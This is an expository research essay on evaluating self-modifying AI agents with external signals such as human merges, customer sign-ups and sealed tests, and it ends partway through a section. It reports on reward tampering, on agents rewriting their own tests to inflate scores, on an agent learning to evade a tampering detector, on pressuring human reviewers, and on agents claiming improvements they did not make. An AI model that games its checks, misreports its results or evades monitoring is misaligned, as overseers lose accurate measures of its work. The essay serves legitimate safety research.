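# Evaluating self-modifying AI systems with signals they cannot write: human acceptance, customer behaviour and external counts

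## What a self-modifying system is and what makes a signal external

A self-modifying AI system changes its own prompts, code, tools, memory or weights, and the changes persist into later runs. Most existing ones are agents, which combine a language model with ordinary software that lets it run commands, edit files and work through a task in many steps. An agent modifies itself when it adds a tool or rewrites its standing instructions, because every later task runs on the altered version. Rewriting a failed answer and trying again doesn't count, because the next task starts from the same agent. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same distinction.

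Such a system needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones, and it usually does this in a loop. The version now in use (the incumbent) proposes a changed version of itself (the candidate). A test scores the candidate, and an acceptance rule then determines whether it replaces the incumbent. Whichever version is kept proposes the next change.

A self-modifying system's score is its weak point. If the system can write the score, the score can rise while the system gets no better, and the loop will still accept the changes. This is why evaluators are interested in external signals, which are measurements that a person or process records and the system cannot write. Examples include a maintainer's decision to accept or reject a proposal, a customer's decision to buy or leave, and a registry's download count.

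### Two loops that exist

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let an agent edit its entire Python codebase. That covered its prompts, its tools and even its overseer, a second model that watches each run for signs of trouble. Every round, the program runs the newest version on a set of benchmarks and stores it in an archive with its results. The best version so far reads the archive, picks an improvement and writes the next version. "Best" means the highest utility:

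U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

Here the score runs from 0 to 1, cost and time are measured per problem, and a run that hits the 300-second limit loses half its utility. Fifteen rounds cost about $7,000. On 50 questions from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs to repair, accuracy rose from 17% to 53%.

Two of the four benchmarks in that run, one on editing files and one on finding where a name is defined in code, were part of the agent's own codebase. Robeyns and colleagues count this as flexibility because the agent can build new tests for itself, but it also means the agent could change some of the tests used to measure it.

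*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundary more carefully. A hyperagent combines two parts in one program, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the program, including itself. It cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying language model or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, it also cannot change the rule that selects which versions produce the next ones. Under that rule, any new version that runs joins the archive, but its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to s/(1 + n), where s rises from 0 towards 1 as the version's score passes the average of the three best versions, and n is the number of working children it already has.

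One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a given research paper. Accuracy on papers kept back for the final test rose from 0 to 71% (the median of five runs), though the zero is misleading because the starting version failed to put its answers in the required format. The labels were decisions human reviewers had made before the run began, so no hyperagent could change them.

In the logs, one hyperagent wrote a performance tracker that copies each generation's score into a file of its own. The hyperagent can edit that file but not the evaluator's record. The selection signal stays external only because the rule for choosing parents uses the evaluator's scores rather than the copy.

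### Forty proposals and no merges

Both of those systems use benchmarks for scoring. But much useful work has no benchmark, so its score has to come from people.

In a hypothetical case, an agent maintains a software library. It can edit its own instructions freely, but to change the library it has to file a proposal, which only two human maintainers can merge. Over six months, the agent files 40 proposals and the maintainers merge none.

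The merge count is external because the agent cannot merge changes itself. But being external doesn't put the count beyond the agent's influence, since a system can have three powers over a signal and this agent lacks only one of them.

### Writing, influencing and reading a signal

Write access is the power to change a recorded value, its definition, or the program that computes it. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents full write access in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. Over ten rounds, language models rewrote both a program that plays an Atari game and the tests that grade the program, while the researchers measured real play out of the models' sight. The final self-score was at least 0.70 out of 1 in all 35 pairings of a model with a game, but in 15 of them the finished program played worse than random button presses. This can happen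 without cheating in any ordinary sense, because an agent that writes tests for the situations it already has in mind will pass them.

Influence is broader than writing and includes any effect the system's actions have on the signal. A useful signal must change when the system's work improves. No coding agent can influence the temperature in Lisbon, for example, so the temperature can't show whether the agent's code is improving. A requirement that the system "cannot influence" a signal can therefore only mean that it cannot influence the signal except by doing better work.

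No real signal quite meets that standard. The library agent can raise its merge count by writing better patches. Without write access, it can also split one trivial fix into ten, write descriptions that make weak patches sound essential, or refile the same idea until a tired maintainer gives in. Raising a signal by changing the measurement or the judge, instead of the thing measured, is usually called tampering, and there are formal results on when a system stands to gain from it. Wearing down a maintainer counts as tampering even though the maintainer approves the merge.

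The power designers most often give a system without noticing is the ability to read its evaluation results. Each hyperagent gets the location of all past results, which helps it find its mistakes but also shows it what the evaluator rewards. In a sealed test, the system never sees the cases or its scores. Guo and colleagues used a sealed test as the gate for new versions, returning only "accept" or "reject", and compared it with a gate that differed only in showing the agent the scores. On the game Breakout, the sealed gate led to better final play for five of six models and a tie for the sixth. With three runs per model and wide scatter between them, this is decent evidence that sealing the test helps, but poor evidence of how much. Sealing can also withhold useful feedback. An agent can tailor its work to a maintainer's comment on a rejected patch, but that comment may also be the most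 useful feedback it gets.

### Who writes the value, the definition and the denominator

A number can be external in one part and not in another. Its parts are the value (the entry itself), the definition (what counts as an entry) and the denominator (what one divides by to get a rate).

| Signal | Who writes the value | Who writes the definition | Who writes the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on the system's own tests | The system, through code it can edit | The system | The system, by adding or deleting tests |
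| Model judge | The judge model | Whoever writes the judge's prompt | Whoever picks the outputs to grade, often the system |
| Sealed test | The operator's test program | The operator | The operator, by fixing the cases |
| Human merge | A maintainer | The maintainers, mostly in their heads | The system, by choosing how much to file |
| Purchase | The customer, through a payment processor | The seller (do refunds and free trials count?) | The seller's analytics (who counts as a visitor?) |
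| Download count | The registry's servers | The registry (do automated downloads count?) | Nobody, since a bare count has none |
| Citation | Later authors, through an index | The index (which journals, and do self-citations count?) | The system, if it decides how many papers to post |

In the merge row, maintainers control the numerator of the merge rate and the agent controls the denominator, so an agent with a few merges could improve its rate just by filing fewer proposals. A better denominator is exposure, the number of proposals on which a person made a decision. In the library case, the agent alone set the denominator of 40, and exposure could be anything from 0 to 40.

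A package's download count is fully external because only the registry can write it, but an agent with internet access could still have almost complete influence over it. The agent could download its own package repeatedly, which would raise the count unless the registry filters such traffic.

A denominator can also be wrong when nobody is gaming it, so someone other than the system should decide who counts as a user. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of 120 sampled sessions from a deployed product, 13 of which came from a single internal account. The evaluators moved their data cleaning ahead of the sampling and were left with 107 sessions from real users.

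The model judge is the row most likely to mislead, because its verdict may be external while all its evidence comes from the system. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, distinguish a transcript-bound evaluator, which sees only what the agent wrote or produced, from an outside evaluator, which reads the state of the world directly, for example from a sales database. In their pilot, which used simulated customers, 44% of the changes that the strongest transcript-bound judge accepted had made things worse. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reaches the same conclusion on public datasets, finding that a judge misses defects when the evidence for them lies outside what it can see. A more capable judge is not much help if its only evidence about sales is the agent's statement that they are up.

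### Goodhart's law

Every signal in the table is a proxy, a quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a proxy tends to become a less accurate measure of the thing it stands for once somebody starts to optimise it.

The coding agent's utility formula can reward an agent for doing no work. An agent that gave up on every problem instantly and for free would earn 0.5, about the same as one that solved every problem but used the whole $10 and nearly all of the 300 seconds. Based on its published averages, the starting version scores roughly 0.6 before any penalty for timeouts, so giving up would have lowered its score by about 0.1 at most. In the actual run, the agent's accuracy on the benchmarks rose.

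### Choosing versions and checking the result

A selection signal determines which candidates survive, while an audit only measures the survivor. Using the same number for both causes a good deal of confusion.

The reason to keep them apart is partly statistical. Suppose the library agent makes 40 edits to its instructions, none of which affects its performance. It scores each version on a noisy test of its own and keeps any that beats the best so far. The second version it scores has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest yet, the third 1 in 3, and so on. On average, the agent would accept 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/41, or about 3.3, edits as improvements, and its score would rise even though its performance had not changed.

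Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) prove the general result in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. With 99 worthless candidates and normally distributed noise, the expected gain is about 2.5 standard deviations of that noise on the selection test and zero on an unbiased audit. They assume the errors are independent across versions. Real loops reuse test cases, which correlates the errors, so these figures are a reference point rather than a forecast.

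The 53% score comes from round 14 and was measured on the same 50 questions that helped choose which version wrote the next. Round 13 scored 27% and round 15 scored 51%. Luck would not explain a rise from 17% to several rounds in the mid-40s, so I would not dismiss the improvement, but 53% is the most favourable figure available.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by holding back test tasks until the end, though they concede that this does nothing to stop an agent from gaming the scores it trains on.

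This kind of separation is less common than one would expect. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and found that 60% reported results on tasks not used for selection. In a random sample that humans coded, the share was 45%. That figure is probably more accurate, because an AI assistant did most of the other coding and tended to credit studies with this separation too readily. In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests. Only one study relied on human raters alone for its audit.

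Fresh tasks are not enough if the judge that selected the system's changes also grades the audit. A judge that favours long answers will select them and then score them highly again at the audit. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends using a different judge or rubric for the final report. This helps only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes, and even models from different companies can share a bias.

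Even a sealed gate is used to select versions, so its score can rise while real performance falls. Detecting this requires a separate measurement that plays no part in the selection. In one run by Guo and colleagues, the gate accepted a new version whose hidden score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2, while such a measurement showed real play falling from 17.6 to 13.8.

In the library case, merges could be used either to choose between versions of the agent's instructions or to audit the agent. They haven't helped with choosing so far, because every version ties at zero. If the agent chooses by its own tests instead, merges can serve as the audit, and the result so far is 0 out of 40. Whether that result reflects on the agent depends on how many of the 40 submissions the maintainers looked at.

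## What theory says about signals a system can influence

Much of the theory of tampering comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to collect more of it. The reward serves the same purpose as merges do for the library agent. A program computes it from input supplied by sensors or people, and the designer hopes that a high total means the agent has done its job. The theory can show when an agent would gain from tampering with a signal, and a related result from statistics sets out a limit on how well any acceptance rule can work with the evidence it receives.

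### Reading a causal influence diagram

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to analyse reward tampering. Each diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. A square node is a decision by the agent, a diamond is a reward the agent tries to maximise, and a circle is anything else that can vary. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision comes from something the agent knows when it decides.

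In a small example, an agent's action can affect both the state of the world and the program that computes its reward, and both affect the reward. The agent can therefore raise its reward by doing the task or by changing how the program computes the score. The designer wants it to raise the reward only by doing the task.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. In the diagram, changing a node can be an instrumental goal only if the node lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. If the designer removes the arrow from the action to the program, the agent no longer has a reason to change the program.

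When every path from a node to the reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence that node is to learn more from it. A maintainer's comments on a rejected patch are an example if they affect future merges only through what the agent does next.

The test rules out an instrumental goal if there is no path, but finding a path shows only that such a goal is possible, because an arrow allows an effect without guaranteeing it.

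In the library case, taking away the agent's write access removes the arrow from the agent to the merge counter but leaves the path through the maintainer.

### Tampering with the function and tampering with its input

Everitt and colleagues separate two kinds of tampering, and they illustrate both in a grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds. The program computes:

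reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

The numbers d and r can each be +1 or −1. They start out wrong, so the program rewards rocks. If the agent passes a user who stands in the grid, the user corrects them to d = +1 and r = −1. The agent can also flip either number by stepping on a special tile. An agent that only maximises reward sets both to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds. This is reward function tampering, and so is walking around the user to avoid the correction.

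In input tampering, the agent leaves the reward function unchanged but feeds it false information. In a second version of the grid world, the reward function receives a view of only four squares near the agent, and the agent can add fake diamonds to that view. The agent earns the most reward by filling the view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

A library agent would be tampering with the function if it edited the script that counts merges, and with the input if it told a maintainer that a patch had passed tests the agent never ran. Wearing a maintainer down is closer to function tampering, because it changes the standard the maintainer applies.

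Whether an act counts as tampering also depends on what the designer assumed would stay fixed. In the grid world, Everitt and colleagues have to state that the agent should leave the tiles alone and not avoid the user, because the physics of the grid doesn't distinguish illegitimate moves from legitimate ones. Maintainers would likewise have to decide whether an accurate but unusually persuasive description counts as tampering.

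### Removing the reason to tamper

One remedy for function tampering comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 description of Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. The agent judges imagined futures by its current reward function, so it gains nothing from the higher scores a rewritten function would give. Everitt and colleagues call this current reward function optimisation. The equivalent in a self-modifying loop is to score a candidate with the incumbent's tests, never with tests introduced in the same edit.

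An agent that foresees a later version of itself following a different reward function has a reason to protect its present one, even from its owner. In the grid world, such an agent avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. Designers can prevent this by having the agent plan as if its current function will guide all its future actions. It then has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the tiles, and it gathers diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents.

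The guarantee requires that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, for example, an agent might change the function to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

Another approach treats feedback as evidence about the user's wishes, which the agent's actions can't change. A variant has the agent pursue the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless course of action. In both designs, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. That is usually welcome, though Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could get information by forcefully interrogating the user. The first approach also requires the designer to specify how feedback relates to the user's wishes, and the agent can't check this from data because it never observes those wishes.

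To counter input tampering, a designer can base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations, which would include, for example, the agent taping pictures to a camera lens. Everitt and colleagues prove only that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed procedure reliably does the task. The function in their proof rewards the agent for following exactly that procedure, and a designer who already knew the procedure could program it directly.

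Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should instead depend on the agent's model of the world. A good model still distinguishes a taped picture from a diamond. The proposal works only if the agent's internal state represents progress on the task and the reward function interprets that state correctly.

Most of these remedies change what the agent maximises when it plans. An operator who builds a self-modifying agent on somebody else's language model usually cannot change this, but can choose the signal and the acceptance rule. In practice, the operator can therefore use the remedies as guidance for designing the loop.

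### Why isolation and encryption may not hold

Everitt and colleagues don't expect locking away or encrypting the reward process to keep working as agents become more capable, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. The agent still has an incentive to tamper, and any improvement in its general ability also makes it better at finding gaps. If it had nothing to gain from tampering, becoming more capable would give it no more reason to try.

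Encryption can protect the stored merge count, but the agent can still influence the maintainer's judgement, because the maintainer has to read what the agent submits.

Removing write access to the score is still worthwhile because it is easy and closes the shortest route to a false score. Everitt and colleagues argue that it should not be treated as sufficient, but this is a prediction about future agents, which they support with reasoning and no experiment.

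### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) changes how the agent learns from feedback. A supervisor scores how good each action would be, including its long-term consequences, so the agent only has to choose the action with the best score now. Ordinarily the supervisor would score the action the agent has just taken, and if that action corrupted the score, learning would reinforce it.

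Decoupled approval draws two actions from the agent's policy, the rule that gives each action its probability. The agent carries out one and asks about the other. Each step of the version for policy gradients, a standard learning method, goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the current state s.
2. It draws an action a and, independently, a query k from the same policy π.
3. It carries out a, which may corrupt the feedback.
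4. It receives a score d = δ(s, k) + c, where δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true approval of the query and c is the corruption.
5. It updates the policy's parameters θ by the rule θ ← θ + α × d × ∇ log π(k | s).

Here α is the step size, and moving θ along the gradient ∇ log π(k | s) makes k more likely. The score therefore strengthens or weakens the query, never the action the agent carried out.

To see why this works, take the average update and split it into two parts:

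E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The first part is what the agent would learn from uncorrupted feedback. The second part is a product of two averages only because the agent drew the action and the query independently. Its last factor is zero because probabilities always sum to one, so a policy can't make every action more likely at once. The corruption therefore has no effect on average, however large it is.

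#### An example with two actions

Suppose the agent can work, which has a true approval of 1, or tamper, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next score. Uesato and colleagues use these numbers in one of their test problems. Let θ be the log-odds of tampering, and suppose the agent initially chooses each action half the time. The gradient of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to θ is then +0.5 for tampering and −0.5 for working.

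With ordinary learning, the agent sees a score of 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers. The average update is ½ × (1 × −0.5) + ½ × (10 × 0.5) = +2.25, which makes the agent more likely to tamper.

With decoupled approval, there are four equally likely cases:

| Action taken | Query | Score received | Score × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | −5.5 |
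| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | +5.0 |

The average is −0.25, which pushes the agent towards working. Tampering still adds 10 to the score, but it helps both queries equally, so the true difference of 1 between them remains.

However, the updates are noisy. Individual updates can be as large as −5.5 or +5.0, while the average is only −0.25. At this starting policy, the agent would need about 220 queries before the average was even one standard error from zero, or about 100 if it first subtracted the mean score, so forty reviews by two maintainers wouldn't be enough.

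Independence can also fail less obviously, through the agent's choice of what to ask about. Uesato and colleagues tried a version based on Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Whenever its policy drifted towards tampering, the agent tampered more and also asked about tampering more, so queries about tampering tended to arrive when scores were inflated. They corrected for this by giving larger updates to actions that the agent rarely asks about. The corrected version favoured working more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs on the two-action problem. The uncorrected version did so in 15% of runs, and ordinary approval learning in none.

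#### The experiment

For a harder test, Uesato and colleagues used a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. The best strategy is to gather the small apples, then unlock a door to a large one. The world stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. They counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

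| Learning method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% probably reflects accidental bumps. That makes it a useful baseline, which the best decoupled agent matched.

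However, approval learning alone accounted for most of the fall from 78%. It cut the rate to 26% or 18%, because an agent that doesn't plan ahead has no reason to seek out future chances to tamper. Decoupling then removed between half and two-thirds of what was left. The figures come from two training runs per method, and the supervisor was a neural network that had learned from the true reward, whereas human supervisors get tired and agents can mislead them.

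The experiment also produced some evidence for the argument about locks. The researchers trained a detector that penalised apparent tampering and could end the episode. The detector caught every tampering episode by a separate agent that had never faced it. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering a shutdown. A detector isn't the same as an encrypted score, but it too left the incentive to tamper in place.

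### A reviewer who can be persuaded about one proposal

The proof for decoupled approval assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the score whatever the agent asks about. This fits a reviewer who has become more generous towards everything, but not one the agent has persuaded to favour a particular proposal. Uesato and colleagues concede that the assumption is too strong for many real settings. They call an action "self-aggrandizing" if it raises the score for queries about that same action.

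Suppose the library agent can fix a bug, with a true approval of 1, or promote a redesign that nobody needs, with a true approval of 0. Promoting the redesign wins the reviewer over, which adds 10 to the next score only if the query is about the redesign. If the agent promotes it with probability p, queries about the redesign score 10p on average, while queries about the bug fix score 1. Decoupled approval therefore steers the agent towards the bug fix when p is below 0.1 and towards the redesign when p is above 0.1. Each step towards the redesign raises p, which raises the redesign's average score further.

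Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee could still hold if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough. The example is consistent with this, but they haven't proved it, and an agent that already promotes its own work in most of its proposals would not meet that condition from the start.

Persuasion inside the proposal itself is worse. Suppose a misleading description raises the score of a worthless patch from 0 to 3. The patch then beats the useful fix every time, whatever else the agent does, because the supervisor reads the misleading description whenever they score the patch. One could also describe this as a failure of the other main assumption, that the supervisor's approval is accurate, but decoupling doesn't help under either description. How easily language models can persuade real reviewers is an empirical question.

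Merge review already has part of the protection that decoupling provides. Uesato and colleagues compare their method with a slower one in which a person scores each proposed action before the agent carries it out, so the action can't affect its own score. Similarly, a maintainer reviews a patch before merging it, so if the patch would alter the merge counter, that change can't help it pass review. The agent can influence the review only through what it writes for the maintainer to read.

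### How well an acceptance rule can do with the evidence it has

Even without tampering, an acceptance rule can tell good candidates from bad ones only by differences that show up in its evidence. Guo and colleagues, who compared acceptance rules in sealed-test experiments, also state a bound on how well any rule can do when it relies on what the agent itself can see.

Let P₊ be the probability distribution of that evidence when the candidate is at least as good as the incumbent, and P₋ the distribution when the candidate is worse. The evidence includes test results, logs and the agent's own reports. An acceptance rule amounts to a set A of possible evidence that leads to acceptance. It can make two errors:

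- False rejection of a good candidate has probability α = 1 − P₊(A).
- False acceptance of a bad candidate has probability β = P₋(A).

Adding them gives α + β = 1 − [P₊(A) − P₋(A)]. The bracket is the difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to one event. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest such difference over all possible events, so the bracket can't exceed it. Therefore:

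α + β ≥ 1 − TV

A randomized rule does no better, because its errors are averages of the errors of deterministic rules. This bound is standard, and the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derive it from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem about statistical tests.

If the distance is 0.2, the two error rates must sum to at least 0.8, so at least one must be 0.4 or more. For example, suppose the only evidence is a test that 95% of good candidates and 75% of bad ones pass. Accepting every candidate that passes gives a false rejection rate of 0.05 and a false acceptance rate of 0.75. If half of all candidates are bad, only about 56% of the accepted ones will be good. Accepting every candidate regardless of the test would give error rates of 0 and 1, so using the test reduces their sum by only 0.2.

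Ten independent tests of this kind raise the distance to about 0.67, and the best rule accepts candidates that pass at least nine. But if one agent wrote all ten tests and they share the same mistaken assumption, they may pass and fail together, in which case the distance stays at 0.2. Further reasoning by the agent about the same results can't increase the distance either, because processing evidence never makes the two distributions easier to tell apart.

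The bound allows internal evidence to be useful in some cases, as Guo and colleagues say. When a candidate fails to start, the agent can see the error message, and that evidence separates broken programs from working ones almost perfectly. The bound matters when good and bad candidates look alike in the agent's evidence. An operator can estimate how alike they look only by comparing that evidence with outcomes measured some other way.

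The same arithmetic applies to external signals. If maintainers never open the library agent's proposals, the merge count is zero whether the patches are good or bad, so the distance is zero too.

#### Many rounds

A self-modifying loop applies its acceptance rule repeatedly, so small chances of a false acceptance add up. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a gate that has to let safe changes through and block unsafe ones. If the gate checks a million proposed changes and the operator wants its false acceptance rates to sum to no more than 1, the rate can average at most one in a million per change.

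Suppose also that the gate uses a single measurement, normally distributed for both kinds of change, with averages one standard deviation apart. The best possible threshold would accept only about 87 safe changes out of a million. If the averages were three standard deviations apart, it would accept about 40,000. When evidence is weak, a strict rule therefore blocks nearly all the safe changes a loop could use to improve. These figures follow from a textbook formula, although Scrivens's paper is a single-author preprint and its broader claims should be treated with caution.

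Scrivens's solution is to replace the statistical judgement with a mathematical proof that a change is safe. That can work for some properties of a program, but it is hard to imagine a proof that maintainers will find a patch useful.

### An untampered signal can still measure the wrong thing

Everitt and colleagues state explicitly that preventing tampering does not solve the problem of choosing a good reward function. A reward function can give a high reward for something the designer never wanted, and an agent can collect that reward without changing the function or its input.

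*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit. No automated gate can reach a decision on every possible program while accepting every improvement and nothing else. If such a gate existed, someone could write a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate would accept it and well if the gate would reject it, so either decision would be wrong. Making the gate random or hiding its details doesn't avoid this result. Because the proof relies on a contrived candidate, it doesn't show how often ordinary gates make mistakes.

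The designer can restore the guarantee by limiting how long each evaluation runs and how many proposals the gate must check, so that the gate can test them all. But the guarantee then covers only improvement on the limited test, and Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the limited score while lowering the true one. This can happen without the system altering the test or its recorded results.

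Something similar could happen to the library agent without anyone contriving it. Maintainers can check a spelling correction in seconds, while checking a fix for a serious bug might take an afternoon. An agent selected on merges could learn to file spelling corrections, describing them accurately and pressuring no one. Its count of genuine merges would rise while the serious bugs remained unfixed.

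## Experiments that change only who or what accepts a modification

Theory can identify which signals an agent would gain from corrupting, but not how much an operator loses in practice by trusting a poor one. Experiments can measure that loss by giving the same agent the same task several times and changing only the evaluator that decides which modifications to keep. Two studies from July 2026 did this, one with a simulated website and the other with Atari games. Other experiments kept the test fixed and varied how much evidence a candidate needed before it replaced the current version.

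### A sign-up page and three evaluators

Park and Choi gave an agent a small web application and the goal of getting more sign-ups. The agent could edit the landing page, the marketing copy and the sign-up steps. It changed a website rather than itself, but the loop worked the same way.

The visitors were simulated. After each change, the simulator checked whether the page had a clear sign-up button, how much data it loaded, how many steps sign-up took and how long the copy was. A formula turned these four properties into a probability of signing up, which the simulator applied to a fixed group of visitors. It reused the same random numbers throughout a run, so the number of sign-ups could change only if the page did.

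The agent didn't know the formula and had no network route to the simulator. Park and Choi checked the lack of a route at the start of each run by confirming that the agent could not fetch a secret string from the simulator's machine.

They compared three evaluators:

- **Self-report:** accepts any change that the agent makes and gives reasons for.
- **Transcript-bound judge:** a stronger model that reads the full page files, the latest change, the agent's explanation and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to reject by default and warned it that decorative additions can bloat a page and reduce sign-ups.
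- **Outside evaluator:** reads the simulator's count and accepts a change only if the count rose.

After a rejection, the program restored the last accepted page. Each evaluator ran three times, for six cycles each time, starting from a page that averaged 33.3 sign-ups.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Share of accepted changes that did not help | Highest sign-up count (mean) | Final sign-up count (mean) |
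|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 18 | 0.56 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Transcript-bound judge | 9 | 0.44 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outside evaluator | 8 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle under every evaluator, so its claims contained no information and the first evaluator accepted everything. In one run with that evaluator, the agent removed two sign-up steps, rewrote the landing page and dropped a verification step, which raised the count from 33 to 104. It then added social proof, an email box and a customer quotation, and the count fell to 91. All six changes were recorded as improvements.

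Two of the numbers in the last row are fixed by definition. An evaluator that accepts only changes that increase the count can't accept one that doesn't help, and its final count must equal its highest. The experiment's empirical finding is about the judge.

#### What the judge got wrong

The judge saw 18 changes, and it accepted four of the ten that did not help and rejected three of the eight that did. Its false acceptance and false rejection rates sum to 0.775, compared with an expected 1 for a judge that ignored its evidence. This modest advantage could be luck, because a judge that accepted nine of the 18 changes at random would include at least five of the eight improvements about 32% of the time.

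The judge's reasons were sensible. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits because the banner seemed to reduce friction, and sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups because it thought they had broken some links. The judge could work out the page's size and the length of its copy from the files, but not how much either mattered to visitors.

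Park and Choi tested this explanation with a second task, in which success meant meeting five written requirements, such as having exactly three sign-up steps and between 40 and 80 words of copy. The judge could check all five by reading the files, and it made no errors. Self-report still accepted useless changes half the time. This is good evidence that the judge's errors on the first task came from missing information. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the useless changes in the second task didn't affect the score, while those the judge accepted in the first task did harm.

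The third improvement that the judge rejected was the removal of an email check. The simulator counted seven more sign-ups, but the judge objected that these would be unverified. A business would probably agree with the judge. If so, the judge rejected only two of seven real improvements, and the outside evaluator's record is worse than its zero suggests. Although that evaluator reads the state of the world directly, the operator chose to have it count sign-ups, so it will accept the removal of an email check every time.

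#### Whether the agent needs the numbers

The outside evaluator also gave the agent the current sign-up count and how much it had changed. These numbers might have helped the agent find better modifications, in which case the acceptance rule would not explain the whole gain. Park and Choi therefore ran three more trials in which the evaluator returned only its verdict. The final count averaged 110.0 in these trials and 113.0 with full feedback, and the individual runs overlapped heavily (104 to 122 and 92 to 130, respectively). The acceptance rule seems to account for most of the gain, although three runs could easily miss a moderate effect of reporting the counts.

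#### How far to trust the figures

The simulator's formula may have determined the result in advance. If it gives no credit for testimonials and penalises long pages, a judge with conventional ideas about marketing is bound to lose. Park and Choi argue that real websites behave this way too, citing reports from large online experiments in which around two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to help. These reports make it credible that a gap exists, but the 44% figure still depends on the formula's weights, as Park and Choi acknowledge.

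Park and Choi also changed their measure of failure after registering their plans, and they disclosed the change. The original definition counted only accepted modifications with exactly zero effect, and all three evaluators score zero under it. The new definition also counts harmful modifications. It is clearly better, but the study was an exploratory pilot with one agent model and one judge.

### A sealed test for game-playing programs

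In the website experiment, the agent couldn't change its evaluator, whereas Guo and colleagues studied agents that could rewrite their own tests. Fifteen of their 35 final programs played worse than random button presses.

Six of the 15 programs that did worse than random play lost every point at Pong, but they scored −21 and random play scores −20.7, so the difference means very little. Five of the 15 came from a single model, Qwen3.6-Plus, which fell below random play in all five games. Cases in which an agent found a good program and then lost it are more informative. One Breakout run reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, climbed back to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while the pass rate on the agent's own tests stayed near 100%.

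#### The algorithm

Guo and colleagues' remedy keeps the agent's tests for debugging but takes away their authority to approve a new version. Each round works as follows:

1. The agent submits a new program and a new set of tests. The system rejects submissions that fail basic validity checks.
2. The system runs the agent's tests and logs the result for the researchers.
3. It plays the incumbent and the candidate on a fixed set of hidden game settings, which gives them average scores b and c.
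4. It computes an allowance for noise, δ = max(δ_min, ρ × |b|), where δ_min and ρ are constants that the operator chooses.
5. If c ≥ b − δ, the candidate and its tests replace the incumbent. Otherwise the system restores the old program together with its old tests.
6. The agent learns only whether the system accepted its submission.

Guo and colleagues list four conditions the design must meet. The system must set the hidden cases, so the agent can't choose easy ones. The agent must not see the cases or the scores, so it can't tailor its program to them. The feedback must be a single accept or reject, so the score can't become a new target. And a rejected version must not carry over into the next round, because measuring a decline doesn't prevent it.

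The allowance lets the score fall over successive modifications. Suppose ρ is 10% and the incumbent scores 20. A candidate that scores 18 passes and becomes the new incumbent, after which 16.2 is enough. Ten such steps would all pass and leave the program with about 35% of its original score. Comparing each candidate with the best version so far, as well as with the incumbent, would prevent this cumulative decline.

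#### Rules about the agent's own tests

The study also tried two rules for repairing self-written tests without adding an outside test. One let the agent make its tests stricter but never weaker, and the other required each candidate to beat a trivial program. On Breakout, both rules left four of six models with lower final scores than no protection. Neither rule tests whether the candidate plays better than the version it would replace. An agent can follow the first by adding strict tests for situations that seldom arise, and almost any program passes the second.

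#### Disclosing the scores

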